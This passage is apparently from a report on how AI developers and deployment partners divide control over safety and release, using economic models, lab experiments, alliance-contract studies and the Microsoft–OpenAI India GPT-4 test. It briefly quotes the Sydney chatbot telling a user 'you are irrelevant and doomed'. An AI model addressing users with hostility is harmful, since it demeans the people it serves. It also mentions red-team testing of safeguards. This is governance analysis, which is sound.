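One more unit of investment always adds 1 to b. It adds 1 to B if the investor has control and ¼ if the other party does. When the mission party has control, its return is 4 + 2 = 6 and the commercial party's is 4 − ½ = 3.5. When the commercial party has control, the mission party's return is 4.5 and the commercial party's is 2. These figures match the paper's general formulas.

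Besley and Ghatak assume diminishing benefits. Here a cost of y²/2 for y units of investment plays the same part, so each party invests up to its return:

| Who has control | Mission party's return | Commercial party's return | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission party | 6 | 3.5 | 51.9 |
| Commercial party | 4.5 | 2 | 39.9 |
| Both, each with a veto | 4 | 4 | 48 |
| Best possible | 8 | 8 | 64 |

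The commercial party's figure of 2 is surprising. Control weakens its incentive to build, because anything it builds would survive a breakdown and benefit the mission party three times as much as itself, which strengthens the mission party's bargaining position. Without control, three-quarters of the commercial party's work would be lost in a breakdown, so the mission party has to pay for its cooperation. The payment in this example is 5.25, so the party with the final say also needs money. A developer that depends on its partner for funds may be unable to pay.

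After costs, the commercial party gets 17.8 when it has control, 18.1 when the mission party has control, and 24 when each has a veto. The mission party gets 33.8 when it has control and 24 when each has a veto. A commercial partner therefore has good reason to ask for a veto even when a veto reduces the combined payoff.

Besley and Ghatak assume that the owner cannot easily hand over control later. In the school example, once the school is improved, the charity would rather give it back and get the full 5 than keep it and get 3. If the charity could do this, the government would expect it and not invest. A mission-driven partner that can sell its controlling share at any time may have the same problem.

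Halonen-Akatwijuka (2010), in *Nature of Human Capital, Technology and Ownership of Public Goods*, challenges another assumption, that each party's work is worth more when talks fail if that party has control. Suppose the mission party is a developer that nobody can replace, because its partner reaches the model only through the developer's servers. If the commercial party has control and talks fail, its work is worth nothing, so its return rises from 2 to 4. The joint surplus under commercial control rises from 39.9 to 49.9, close to the 51.9 under mission-party control. If only the commercial party invested, it should have control. A partner that holds a copy of the model, or can switch to a rival's, is closer to Besley and Ghatak's original case.

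Their explanation of why control matters also applies less when the parties want different kinds of good. In an extension they call "ideology", the owner chooses the design, and the other party values only part of the result. With valuations of 6 and 5, the commercial party's return is 5 if it has control but only 2.25 if the mission party has control and chooses a design that its partner finds worthless. *Price of Intelligence* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2025) gives an example of how far social aims can diverge. A firm that weighs welfare as well as profit should price its AI close to the cost of supplying it, while one worried about job losses should at first charge more than the profit-maximising price.

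### When the parties should share control

A safer model protects both companies from scandal, but the company that controls customer accounts can keep the revenue they generate. *Control Rights in Complex Partnerships* (Francesconi and Muthoo, 2011) places such goods on a scale from α = 0, where both parties benefit whoever has control, to α = 1, where the party in control can shut the other out completely. Besley and Ghatak's rule applies at 0 and Grossman and Hart's at 1.

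If only the commercial party invests and the other numbers stay the same, Francesconi and Muthoo's formula gives control to the mission party when α is below 0.46 and to the commercial party when it is above. Sharing control is never best with a single investor. When both invest but one party's work matters far more, that party should have sole control unless α is low and the other party values the good more.

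Shared control is best when both investments matter about equally and α is high, because each party then needs some bargaining power to keep investing. Francesconi and Muthoo conclude that the party that values the good less should get the larger share. This result depends on how much of a party's work survives its departure. If 90% survives and α is 1, their formulas give the mission party 28% of the control rights. If a quarter survives, as in the safety example, they give it 63%, and it should keep sole control until α reaches about 0.7. Written procedures and code mostly remain usable after a split, but the other party loses the help of staff who know a hospital's doctors unless those staff change employers.

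Shared control here means each party decides some matters alone, while joint control means each can veto everything. Francesconi and Muthoo recommend joint control only when α is low and the party that values the good less makes a much more important investment. In the safety example, with α at 0, joint control becomes better than control by the mission party once a unit of the commercial party's investment produces about 1.7 times as much as a unit of the mission party's. A joint venture can combine shared and joint control by giving each partner its own field and requiring both to agree on a few reserved matters.

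Partners may fail to reach the best arrangement even when they know what it is. If neither can pay the other, they will switch only if both gain. In the safety example, both gain from moving from commercial control to mission control, though the commercial party gains only a little. The commercial party would reject a move from a mutual veto to mission control, because its payoff would drop from 24 to 18.1. The initial arrangement therefore matters a great deal, and a veto granted early is hard to remove.

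The rule changes again when there are more partners. Francesconi and Muthoo consider a government that partners with several charities and makes all the investment. If α is low and the government cares less than the average charity, control should go to the charity that could make the least use of the government's work after a breakdown, which may not be the charity that cares most.

### People and rivals outside the partnership

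All these models rank arrangements by the partners' joint surplus, which Besley and Ghatak note may differ from social welfare. If safety also helped outsiders, the case for the arrangement with the most investment would be stronger. But partners also invest in making a model more capable and more widely used, which can hurt outsiders. An arrangement that encourages both partners to invest heavily may therefore be the worst one for everybody else. Competition also matters, because companies that delay a release for more testing risk losing customers to less cautious rivals, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

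Gans (2025), in *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, models competition between socially minded and for-profit developers and firmly concludes that such governance cannot control artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The model generously assumes that the risks are real, safe products are possible, and some funders will pay for safety at the expense of profit. Even so, a socially minded developer can draw users away from for-profit firms' unrestricted products only at a prohibitive cost. The for-profit firms know this, so they develop those products anyway.

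Such a cost could come from price competition with an unrestricted rival. Suppose users value an unrestricted model at 10 and a restricted one at 8, and each costs 1 per user to run. The rival can cut its price to 1 without losing money, which leaves its users 9 better off. To match that, the safe developer would have to pay each user 1 and also cover the running cost of 1, so it would lose 2 on every user for as long as the rival stayed in the market.

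The 2023 version, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, went further and concluded that the safe developer has neither the incentive nor the ability to restrain its rivals. The published version allows that it could restrain them at great expense, which leaves some room for a developer with very rich backers or a market where it has to compete only briefly.

The argument implies a limit on what a developer gains from having the final say over a partner. A ban on some use stops that use only on the developer's own model, and customers may buy the same thing elsewhere. The ban does more good when rivals are well behind, when they adopt the same limit, or when the law imposes it on everyone. Gans's result is also about restraining other firms' products, so it can still be worthwhile for a developer to prevent harm from its own, especially where customers such as hospitals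 prefer a restricted model.

### Control that depends on a safety standard

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models an arrangement in which control passes from one party to another once a company meets a verified standard. In the model, a user wants an AI agent to shop or send messages through the user's account on an online platform. The platform might refuse access because the agent is a security risk or because it threatens the platform's business. In a deployment partnership, the developer is like the platform because it can refuse access, and the co-deployer is like the company that supplies the agent.

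If the platform has control, the agent provider fears being shut out and invests too little. If the user has control, the provider invests slightly more but ignores part of the risk to others. Under what Zhang and Xu call certified delegation, the platform can still refuse a provider that misses a published risk threshold, but it cannot refuse one that gets below the threshold merely because the operator is automated.

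Expected harm in the model is K = 0.15/(1 + 2i), where i is the provider's investment. In the simulation, the best threshold is 0.0305, and meeting it requires an investment of 1.96. The provider would invest only 1.01 under platform control and 1.08 under user control. Compared with the best possible outcome, the loss is 19.5% under platform control, 17.5% under user control and 9.5% under certification.

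Zhang and Xu chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from real disputes. When certification replaces platform control, welfare rises by 1.08, but only 0.023 of that gain, about 2%, comes from lower expected harm. Nearly all the rest comes from higher output, because the model uses a single kind of investment for both usefulness and compliance. The model does not cover a co-deployer that could improve its product without improving its safeguards. The simulation therefore supports certification better as protection against hold-up than as protection against accidents.

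Certification beats both alternatives only if the threshold is between 0.022 and 0.047. A looser standard changes little, and a much stricter one can lead the provider to give up on certification, which leaves the platform with its veto. Measurement error raises the investment needed to pass. If the certifier's reading has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.005, a provider that must have a 90% chance of passing has to invest about 2.6, a third more than with exact measurement.

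Some unsafe providers will pass by luck and some safe ones will fail, so Zhang and Xu call for monitoring and suspension after certification, as well as a right of appeal. They also warn that a platform that controls the certificate without outside review could use it to keep competitors out. A developer that both wrote the safety test and sold a rival product would raise the same concern.

### Unknown values and disagreements about risk

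Besley and Ghatak's rule requires knowing which party cares more. Francesconi and Muthoo assume that both parties know each other's valuations, and leave private valuations to future research. That is a strong assumption for companies that all profess concern for safety.

A party has reason to exaggerate how much it cares when the partners are allocating control, and to play it down when they are settling payments. In the safety example, the mission party pays half the gap between the two valuations, multiplied by the extra safety that cooperation adds. If it could convince its partner that it valued safety at 4 instead of 6, it would pay about 2.6 instead of 5.25. Auctioning control wouldn't reliably reveal who cares more about safety, because a company may also bid for the revenue or to shut out a competitor.

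Uncertainty strengthens the case for a mutual veto. Suppose one company values safety at 6 and the other at 2. Nobody can tell which is which when they draft their agreement, but it becomes clear before they invest. Giving control to the right company yields 51.9, giving it to the wrong one yields 39.9, and a mutual veto yields 48 either way. Sole control is better only if the chance of choosing the right company exceeds about 68%.

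But the 48 assumes that the partners always reach agreement, which is less likely if they still misjudge each other's values when they bargain. At even odds, the veto's advantage over sole control is only 2.1. A deadlock would destroy a product worth 64 after the partners had paid for it. If sole control never led to a breakdown, a 3.3% chance of deadlock would cancel the veto's advantage.

Companies may also care equally about safety but disagree about the facts. Suppose a serious incident would cost each company 100. The developer believes that a unit of safety work cuts the chance of an incident by 6 percentage points, and the co-deployer believes the cut is 2 points. They again value a unit at 6 and 2, and if neither persuades the other, they invest as before. But the true value of a unit is the same for both companies, so it is worth 12 to the pair if the developer is right and 4 if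 the co-deployer is right.

If the developer is right, the joint surplus is 89.9 when it has control, 65.9 when the co-deployer does, and 80 with a mutual veto. If the co-deployer is right, the surplus is 13.9 when either party has control and 16 with a mutual veto. Control by the developer, the more worried party, is therefore best unless its chance of being right is below about 18%. This is because both companies tend to invest too little, so a party that overestimates the danger partly corrects the shortfall.

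Decisions about release are different because excessive caution has a direct cost. In the early-release example, waiting for tests was worth 5 and immediate release −2, so a cautious partner with the final say saved 7. If the harm from early release had actually been 4 instead of 12, releasing early would have been worth 6, and waiting would have cost 1. A partner that overestimates harm this much on every release will cost the partnership money each time.

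Tests can settle some disagreements about risk, but they cannot show how much a company cares about it. Partners who disagree about the facts can agree in advance on a test whose result decides who has control. If neither can influence the test, both may sign willingly, since each expects the result to favour its own view.

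## Experiments and contract data from other industries

The models assume that companies give up control whenever they would gain by it, and that each party works as hard as its payoff justifies. Experimenters have tested these assumptions in laboratories, where they can set the payoffs exactly. Other researchers have read alliance contracts to see which party got which rights, but neither group studied AI partnerships.

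### Keeping control at a loss

In *The Lure of Authority* (2013), Fehr, Herz and Wilkening turned Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority into a computer game. The 504 participants, mostly students in Zurich, earned about $35 on average for a one-hour session.

In each round, a principal and an agent look for a good card among 36. One card lies face up and pays each of them 10 points. Among the others, one pays the principal 40, another pays the agent 40, and the remaining 33 pay nothing. Each player chooses a probability of learning what every card is worth, at a cost of 25 points times the square of that probability, so a 50% chance costs 6.25 points. The principal starts with control and can hand it to the agent for the round. The player without control recommends a card, and the player with control picks one. After each round, players switch to a new, randomly chosen partner.

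In the version that most favours delegation, the agent's favourite card still gives the principal 35 points. According to the model, a principal who keeps control should search with a probability of 45% and the agent with 35%, which gives her 23.3 points on average. If she delegates, she should cut her search to 25% while the agent raises his to 55%, which gives her 25.6. She sometimes loses 5 points because the agent chooses his favourite card over hers, but she spends less on searching and the agent searches more.

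Every principal in this version should therefore have delegated, but they did so in only 42.7% of rounds. In a second version, where delegating was better by a smaller margin, they delegated in 35.5%. Principals who delegated earned about 45% more than those who kept control in the first version and 30% more in the second. When the agent's favourite card paid the principal only 20, she should have kept control, and principals delegated about 15% of the time.

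Low expectations of agents' effort explain few of the decisions to keep control. Fehr and colleagues asked principals how hard they thought the agents would work, and based on those answers, 92% of the decisions to keep control in the first version lowered the principal's expected earnings. Inexperience doesn't explain much either. In a longer, 50-round experiment with a larger gain from delegating, principals still delegated only 56.5% of the time in the second half.

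Much of the reluctance to delegate seems to come from a dislike of being overruled. A principal who has delegated may discover her own best card and then see the agent choose his. She earns the same as if she had discovered nothing, but principals who had this experience were significantly less likely to delegate in the next round than those who had stayed uninformed. Principals also delegated more often in a version where they never learned the cards and so could not be overruled, even though delegating paid less there.

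Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured this reluctance in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. They asked each principal for the lowest agent effort at which she would delegate a decision. At that level, she should find delegating and keeping control equally attractive. Each option also amounts to a lottery over sums of money, so in a separate part of the experiment the subjects said how much certain money they would accept in place of each lottery when no decision rights were at stake. On average they valued the delegation lottery about 17% more highly, which means they had required that much extra before they would give up the decision.

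A premium that large would block some of the useful transfers of control described earlier. In the example of the mission-driven and commercial parties who both work on safety, the commercial party got 17.8 when it had control and 18.1 when the mission party did. If the commercial party wanted 17% more before giving up control, it would hold out for about 20.8. The mission party would gain 11.7 from the transfer, so it could pay the extra 2.7 if it had the cash. Without the cash, the transfer would not happen and the partners would lose a joint gain of 12.

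The students in these experiments were playing for $35, whereas company boards have lawyers and analysts who can work out what a right is worth. In experiments on teams, those that reached decisions smoothly placed much less value on control for its own sake than individuals did, often none, but teams that argued placed a very high value on it. A company whose safety and sales staff disagree might therefore be less willing to give up a veto than one that is united. The experiments also left out the risk that a partner will change its aims or be bought by a competitor, which is a good reason to keep control.

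Fehr and colleagues concluded that property rights may be hard to move between firms, because the people who hold decision rights may oppose a change even when they would profit from it. This strengthens the case for a developer and a co-deployer to agree early about when control will change hands.

### Effort under someone else's control

Aghion and Tirole predicted that a subordinate works less when he is more likely to be overruled. In the card game, effort fell more than they predicted. Between 30% and 50% of subordinates, depending on the version, did not search at all, which was almost never sensible. A 5% chance of learning the cards cost only 0.06 points and was worth about 0.5 points to the subordinate, even if the controlling player had a 65% chance of being informed.

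Players with control made the opposite mistake and searched too much. In the version where the two players' interests conflicted most, principals who kept control searched about 10 percentage points more than the model predicted, and their agents searched about 10 points less. Both sides earned less than they could have. But the model's broader predictions held up well. Informed players with control almost always chose their own favourite card, and uninformed ones followed the subordinate's recommendation about 95% of the time.

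Subordinates who lose authority cut their effort more than the model predicts, so the loss does more harm. If Microsoft could overrule the Duke team on every detail of Scout, the team might stop looking for new problems instead of looking a little less. But hospitals also look for problems to protect their patients, a reason the students in the experiment didn't have. The finding fits a software reseller better, because its staff may never meet the people a faulty model harms.

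Supervision can also reduce goodwill. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, gave an agent 120 points and let him pass any number of them to a principal, who received double. A selfish agent would pass nothing. Before he chose, the principal could either leave him free or set a low minimum. The agents, students in Zurich, said what they would do in each case:

| Minimum the principal could set | Average transfer when left free | Average transfer under the minimum |
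|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

A minimum of 5 forced the most selfish agents to pass something, but it roughly halved the principal's income, from about 50 points to 24. The loss nearly disappeared with a minimum of 20, because the extra points from selfish agents roughly offset what generous agents withheld.

Other laboratories have not always found such a large effect. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) report that the share of people who resent control varies between countries, and that it is unclear whether their resentment usually outweighs the benefits of control. They suggest that a country's institutions may affect how people react. The same could be true of industries. A bank that already answers to auditors may treat one more audit as routine, while a start-up may resent it.

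If these results carry over, a weak check could be worse than none. Suppose a partner voluntarily has people review 25% of flagged conversations, and the developer then requires it to review at least 5%. The partner could take the rule as a sign of distrust, or as the new target, and cut its reviews to 12%. A 20% minimum would leave much less room for such a cut. A rule can also backfire in Laufer and colleagues' model, but through a different mechanism.

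But the agents in this experiment were giving a gift that no contract required, and the principal could see the result. A co-deployer that skips a safety test it was paid to run is breaking a promise, and the experiment gives developers no reason to trust it not to. Partners who need both goodwill and proof could agree on audits before either has done anything wrong, and apply them to both sides, so that an audit is less of a sign of distrust.

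### Who gets control in biotechnology alliances

Small biotechnology firms often develop drugs with money from large pharmaceutical companies, so they are a natural comparison for AI developers financed by cloud companies. In *The Control of Technology Alliances*, Lerner and Merges (1998) listed 25 rights that an alliance contract can give to one side, such as the right to manufacture the product, to market it alone or to shelve the project, and counted how many went to the financing company. The working-paper version, *The Control of Strategic Alliances*, describes a sample of 200 contracts.

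The small firm's financial condition was the most important influence on control in the data, although in theory control should go to whoever can use it best. Biotechnology firms with more revenue, research spending and financial resources gave up fewer rights, even after Lerner and Merges controlled for the year of signing, earlier dealings between the two firms and the type of product. The financing company received more rights in early-stage projects. Theory suggests the reverse, since early research is the hardest to specify in a contract and depends most on the researchers. Lerner and Merges note that firms with early projects may also be short of money.

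ALZA, a Californian firm that developed ways of delivering drugs, gave control of the company to its Swiss partner Ciba-Geigy in a January 1978 deal. At the time, ALZA had little more than $1 million in the bank and was spending $2 million a month more than it earned. Ciba-Geigy got eight of the eleven seats on ALZA's board, 80% of the votes, a majority on the committee that approved research projects, and the power to block alliances with anyone else. It could also license and manufacture all of ALZA's current and future products.

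This nearly complete formal authority didn't give Ciba-Geigy real authority. ALZA's researchers went around Ciba-Geigy's middle managers or ignored their instructions, and the two firms quarrelled often. In November 1981 Ciba-Geigy agreed to end the alliance and sell its shares back. An investor in an AI developer could meet the same resistance, because the engineers who understand a model work for the developer and could quietly slow a project.

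ImmuLogic, which was developing allergy drugs, avoided ALZA's position. Its managers feared that a pharmaceutical company would drag out negotiations until ImmuLogic was nearly out of money and then demand concessions, so the company sold shares to the public in May 1991 and signed an alliance with Marion Merrell Dow that December. ImmuLogic kept many rights, including an equal role in planning U.S. marketing.

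Factors other than wealth could also explain these differences. ALZA's managers had directed its research poorly during the 1970s, which gave Ciba-Geigy a reason to want control other than exploiting a weak partner. Across the sample, financially healthy firms may also be better run, in which case giving them more rights would be efficient.

Changes in the stock market help to separate the two explanations, because a small firm doesn't become worse at research when investors lose interest in biotechnology. *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?* compares the results of 200 biotechnology agreements signed between 1980 and 1995. When little equity finance was available, agreements that gave most of the control to the larger company were significantly less successful than others. The partners were also more likely to renegotiate them if the market recovered. The comparison is imperfect because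 firms that sign alliances in bad years may differ from those that sign in good ones, but it suggests that bargaining power gave larger companies control that the smaller firms should have had, and that the projects suffered.

Bargaining power was not the only influence on how partners divided control. In May 1992 Repligen, a biotechnology firm in better financial shape than most, agreed with Eli Lilly to develop a treatment for inflammation after heart attacks. Lilly, which had experience selling drugs, took charge of marketing. Repligen kept control of the main drug's development and of manufacturing, unless it ran into severe trouble with regulators. To keep manufacturing, Repligen accepted a lower royalty of 5% of the sales price. In return, it would supply the drug to Lilly at about 15% of the sales price, which it expected to exceed its costs. The drug reached human trials in thirteen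 months. But the sensible division of rights did not secure Lilly's long-term commitment, and Lilly pulled out in 1995, citing a change in its priorities.

Repligen's contract also shows that partners can trade one right for another, or for money. Lerner and Merges found that rights mostly didn't come in fixed bundles. Of the 300 possible pairs, only 10 appeared together at least two-thirds of the time. A developer and a cloud company could likewise negotiate release, access and monitoring separately, so that losing on one doesn't mean losing on all three.

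Regulators require trials before a company can sell a new drug, whichever partner in an alliance manages them. A poor division of control rights can waste money or end work on a promising drug, but a biotechnology firm short of money cannot sign away the requirement to show that the drug is safe. Many AI releases need no comparable approval, so a developer in the same position could give up the right to delay a release or insist on a filter, and no outside body would necessarily replace that check.

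Anthropic also has far more revenue than any firm in ALZA's position, so it doesn't face the same immediate threat of running out of cash. But it still depends on the cloud companies for sales and computing. A supplier that can delay computing capacity might get concessions much as a pharmaceutical company with cash once did. Microsoft's rights over OpenAI's models have also changed as each company's need for the other changed.

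### Internet portals and conditional control

Internet portals of the late 1990s, such as Yahoo and Lycos, are a closer parallel to a cloud company's catalogue of models. Smaller companies wanted to reach the portals' millions of visitors. In December 1998 Autoweb, a site for researching and buying cars, signed a 13-month deal with Yahoo for links and advertising. Yahoo kept sole responsibility for how the links looked, and Autoweb could not show links to Yahoo's competitors on its front page.

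Elfenbein and Lerner (2003), in *Ownership and Control Rights in Internet Portal Alliances, 1995-1999*, studied more than 100 such agreements. They found support for Grossman and Hart's basic reasoning about ownership and for a later extension, in which a partner with little money and little bargaining power can end up with fewer rights than would be efficient. The pattern in biotechnology therefore isn't just a product of long drug trials or of small firms' dependence on a few pharmaceutical companies.

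A companion paper, *Designing Alliance Contracts* (Elfenbein and Lerner, 2003), looked at clauses that give one party extra rights if a particular event occurs, such as a failure to reach a target. In effect, these clauses let a test decide who has control. Elfenbein and Lerner drew on the economist Wouter Dessein's argument that a company can show its good intentions by offering its partner such a right.

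A developer could let a hospital suspend a model if an outside test finds that too many attempts to get past its safeguards succeed. If a suspension would cost the developer 20, a careful developer with a 5% chance of failing the test would lose 1 on average by making the offer, and a careless developer with a 50% chance would lose 10. If the hospital will pay 4 more to a developer that makes the offer, only the careful one gains by making it. The offer therefore gives the hospital information that a public statement about safety could not, because the careless developer could issue the same statement for free.

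Dessein's argument implies that partners will use more of these clauses when they know less about each other and about the market. Consistent with this, Elfenbein and Lerner found that contracts in younger parts of the internet industry contained more of them, and that the number fell as each part matured. They used an industry's age to measure uncertainty, but this measure is rough because lawyers also learn over time which clauses are worth including.

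Elfenbein and Lerner (2012) found in *Exclusivity, contingent control rights, and the design of internet portal alliances* that the more exclusively one party was bound to the other, the more likely the other was to receive conditional rights. Portals' partners were also more likely to receive these rights when they themselves could not deal with other portals. A developer that agrees to sell through a single cloud company could likewise ask for the right to leave if the company misses agreed standards for screening customers.

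Portal contracts could rely on easily collected figures, such as site visits. Misuse of an AI model is much harder to count, and a clause that depends on the misuse rate would give the party that holds the logs a reason to look less carefully. Outside testers can check a model's safeguards without that problem, but they cannot see how a co-deployer treats its paying customers.

Research on portals was possible because listed US companies had to file their important contracts, although they could ask to keep parts confidential. The sample therefore leans towards large deals and listed companies, and the contracts show what each side got but not what it had asked for. There is far less to compare for AI partnerships. The FTC's staff report covered three cloud companies' deals with two developers, too few for statistical analysis, and did not always specify which deal contained which term. More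 contracts should become public as developers such as Anthropic list their shares.

### Why multinationals moved away from shared ownership

Biotechnology and portal alliances mostly divided rights between companies that stayed separate. Joint ventures go further by sharing ownership, and American multinationals became much less willing to form them in the 1980s and 1990s. *The Costs of Shared Ownership* (Desai, Foley and Hines, 2004) uses data on the foreign affiliates of US companies to examine why.

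They found that companies were most likely to own an affiliate outright when they coordinated production across several countries, transferred technology to the affiliate or used it to reduce their worldwide taxes. Each of these activities can create conflict between a parent company and a local partner. For instance, a parent may want its affiliate to sell parts cheaply to a sister factory abroad, which cuts the affiliate's profit and therefore the partner's share.

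Companies choose their ownership and trading patterns together, so a simple comparison couldn't show which caused which. Desai, Foley and Hines therefore studied what companies did when some countries lifted their limits on foreign ownership and when the United States reformed its taxes in 1986. In response to these changes, companies took full ownership more often and traded more within the firm. A 4% increase in full ownership was associated with a 3% increase in trade between a company's own units.

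A developer that serves every customer from one set of models resembles these integrated companies. If it formed a joint venture with a bank in each country, and each bank could veto changes to the model, it would have to keep old versions running or negotiate every update with every bank. A developer whose partner adapts a separate copy of the model for one hospital system would have much less to coordinate, and so less reason to avoid sharing ownership.

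Some of the decline also happened because governments stopped requiring local partners, which let companies that had never wanted a joint venture buy the partner out or start again alone. Rules that keep sensitive data in the country, or that reserve defence work for domestic firms, could push AI developers back towards local partners. The data covered ownership, trade and taxes, so they cannot show whether a second owner made the affiliates' products safer. This research treats a local partner's objection to the parent's plans as a drawback, even when the objection would have protected the affiliate's customers.

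## Case record: Microsoft, OpenAI and their joint safety board

The contracts from biotechnology and internet portals show which partner held a right, but not how often the other partner ignored it. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that a joint panel, the Deployment Safety Board, would review new models before release, but in 2022 Microsoft gave users in India access to one before the board had reviewed it. The board was separate from OpenAI's directors, who ran the nonprofit that controlled the company and could fire its chief executive, Sam Altman.

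### How the safety board was supposed to work

Microsoft (2023) described the joint safety board in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit that autumn. Microsoft and OpenAI set up the board's processes in 2021. They defined capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needed a review before its first release or its "downstream deployment", its use in a product such as Microsoft's Bing search engine. The paper doesn't list the thresholds.

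For each review, staff documented how they had looked for, measured and reduced risks. These documents covered adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and sometimes evaluations by outsiders. The review also assessed what the model could do, which reviewers needed to know to apply capability thresholds. Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product, which can have filters and other limits that the bare model lacks. By October 2023, several leading models had gone through the joint review, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March.

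Microsoft pointed out that the companies had done this well before any law required it. But its paper doesn't name the safety board's members, say how many came from each company or explain what vote an approval took. If approval needed a majority, a company with half the seats could block a release, and a company with most of the seats could clear its own product over its partner's objections. The paper also doesn't mention a penalty for deploying without a review or say whose job it was to notice that a model needed one.

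Microsoft expected the process to change over time. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) refers to the safety board as OpenAI's own and leaves open whether it still operates.

### The test in India

Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models. OpenAI shared its next model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022. Only a few Microsoft teams had access to OpenAI's code and model weights (the learned numbers needed to run a model), according to a 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Lokmat Times.

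The fullest account of what happened next comes from an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's summary, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), the investigation reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022, against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the safety board. Bing users didn't know they were trying an unreleased model.

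They could see its answers, however. On 23 November 2022 a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor to the new Bing. The reply may not have come from GPT-4, because Microsoft had also tested older models in India.

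Few people noticed until February 2023, when Microsoft launched the new Bing and its hostile replies in long conversations made the news. Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported similar problems in the November version.

OpenAI's directors found out about the test by chance, when an employee told an independent director about it after a directors' meeting, according to Windows Central's summary of a later *Wall Street Journal* account. Altman had attended the meeting but hadn't mentioned the test. The *New Yorker* identified the director as Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and quoted the researcher Jacob Hilton as saying the episode was "kind of completely ignored".

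Press accounts leave unclear how much Altman knew about the test at that meeting. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises the *Journal*'s reporting, lists the test among the things he failed to tell the directors. According to Madhyamam, OpenAI's leadership didn't know about the test at the time. Both could be true if Altman learned of it after it began but before the meeting. If he didn't know, Microsoft alone was responsible for not telling the directors. Windows Central reported that OpenAI's lead lawyer rejected the *Journal*'s allegations.

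The *Journal* also reported a problem that did not involve Microsoft's conduct. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. If that is right, the directors could not rely on Microsoft to wait for the safety board or on their own chief executive to report its decisions accurately.

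Microsoft's explanation of the India tests changed. Its February 2023 statement mentioned only earlier models. Spokesperson Frank Shaw later told the *New York Times* that the tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company then confirmed that they had. Madhyamam's summary gives no reason for the change.

### What witnesses said under oath

Much of this story rests on press reports, some citing unnamed sources. Part of it also came up in sworn testimony in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. He sued Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit's mission. The trial took place in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

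Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on its preparations for AGI until 2024, gave the most direct testimony on India. She said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 there through Bing before the safety board evaluated it, which supports the central claim in the press reports. Her testimony, as TechCrunch reported it, did not cover whether OpenAI had advised against the test or what Altman knew.

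McCauley testified by video about the directors' loss of trust in Altman. She said their main way of overseeing the business depended on information from him, and they had little confidence in that information. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported that she had joined the board in 2018 believing the nonprofit structure could resist pressure from investors. Neither Piedmont Exedra nor TechCrunch quotes her on the India test, so the account of the employee who told her about it still depends on the *Journal* and the *New Yorker*.

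According to The Verge's coverage of the trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), Toner said in her deposition that building AI models is closer to alchemy than to chemistry, so there is no clear-cut way to test them for safety. She said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. She also said she had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because the directors were often poorly informed. Shivon Zilis, a former director with close ties to Musk, also testified that nobody had told the directors about the launch in advance.

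Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had made a related accusation in a 52-page memo to the independent directors in 2023, but his evidence was second-hand and should be treated with care. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he told OpenAI's lawyer in October 2025 that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. His information had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and he hadn't checked it with the colleague whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported.

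David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, testified that a nonprofit's directors could not accept a skipped review even if the model turned out to be safe. He assumed that Molo would prove the facts, so his testimony is an opinion about directors' duties and adds no evidence about what Altman did.

OpenAI's witnesses described a company that takes safety seriously. Jeremy Kolter, an AI safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and an OpenAI director, testified that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety and that he hadn't seen the company put profit first, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He joined in August 2024, so his experience is weak evidence about 2022. Microsoft's lawyers mostly asked witnesses to confirm that Microsoft had not been present at the events they described. That was a sensible defence against most of Musk's claims,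 but not against Campbell's, because Microsoft ran the test in India.

### An ordinary product test or a broken rule

Campbell said the model itself posed no huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". On this view, a company that skips a review when little is at stake will find it easier to skip one later, when the model might help someone build a weapon. A low-risk case is also the easiest one in which to insist on the rule, since a short delay would have done Microsoft little harm.

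The defence of the test is that online products are usually developed this way. Search companies routinely try changes on a small share of users, and Microsoft had been trying chat features in India for two years. Microsoft counts gradual release among its safety measures because a small group of users can expose a problem before it reaches everyone. Toner's point about testing supports this defence. If nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour in the laboratory, the companies might learn more from a few thousand conversations with real users than from a committee reading documents.

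The agreement can also be read narrowly. Microsoft's paper requires a review before a "first release or downstream deployment" and doesn't mention small tests. The paper dates from a year after the test, so the wording in force in 2022 may have been different. Because Microsoft reviewed finished products by itself, its staff could have considered a Bing trial a matter for Microsoft alone.

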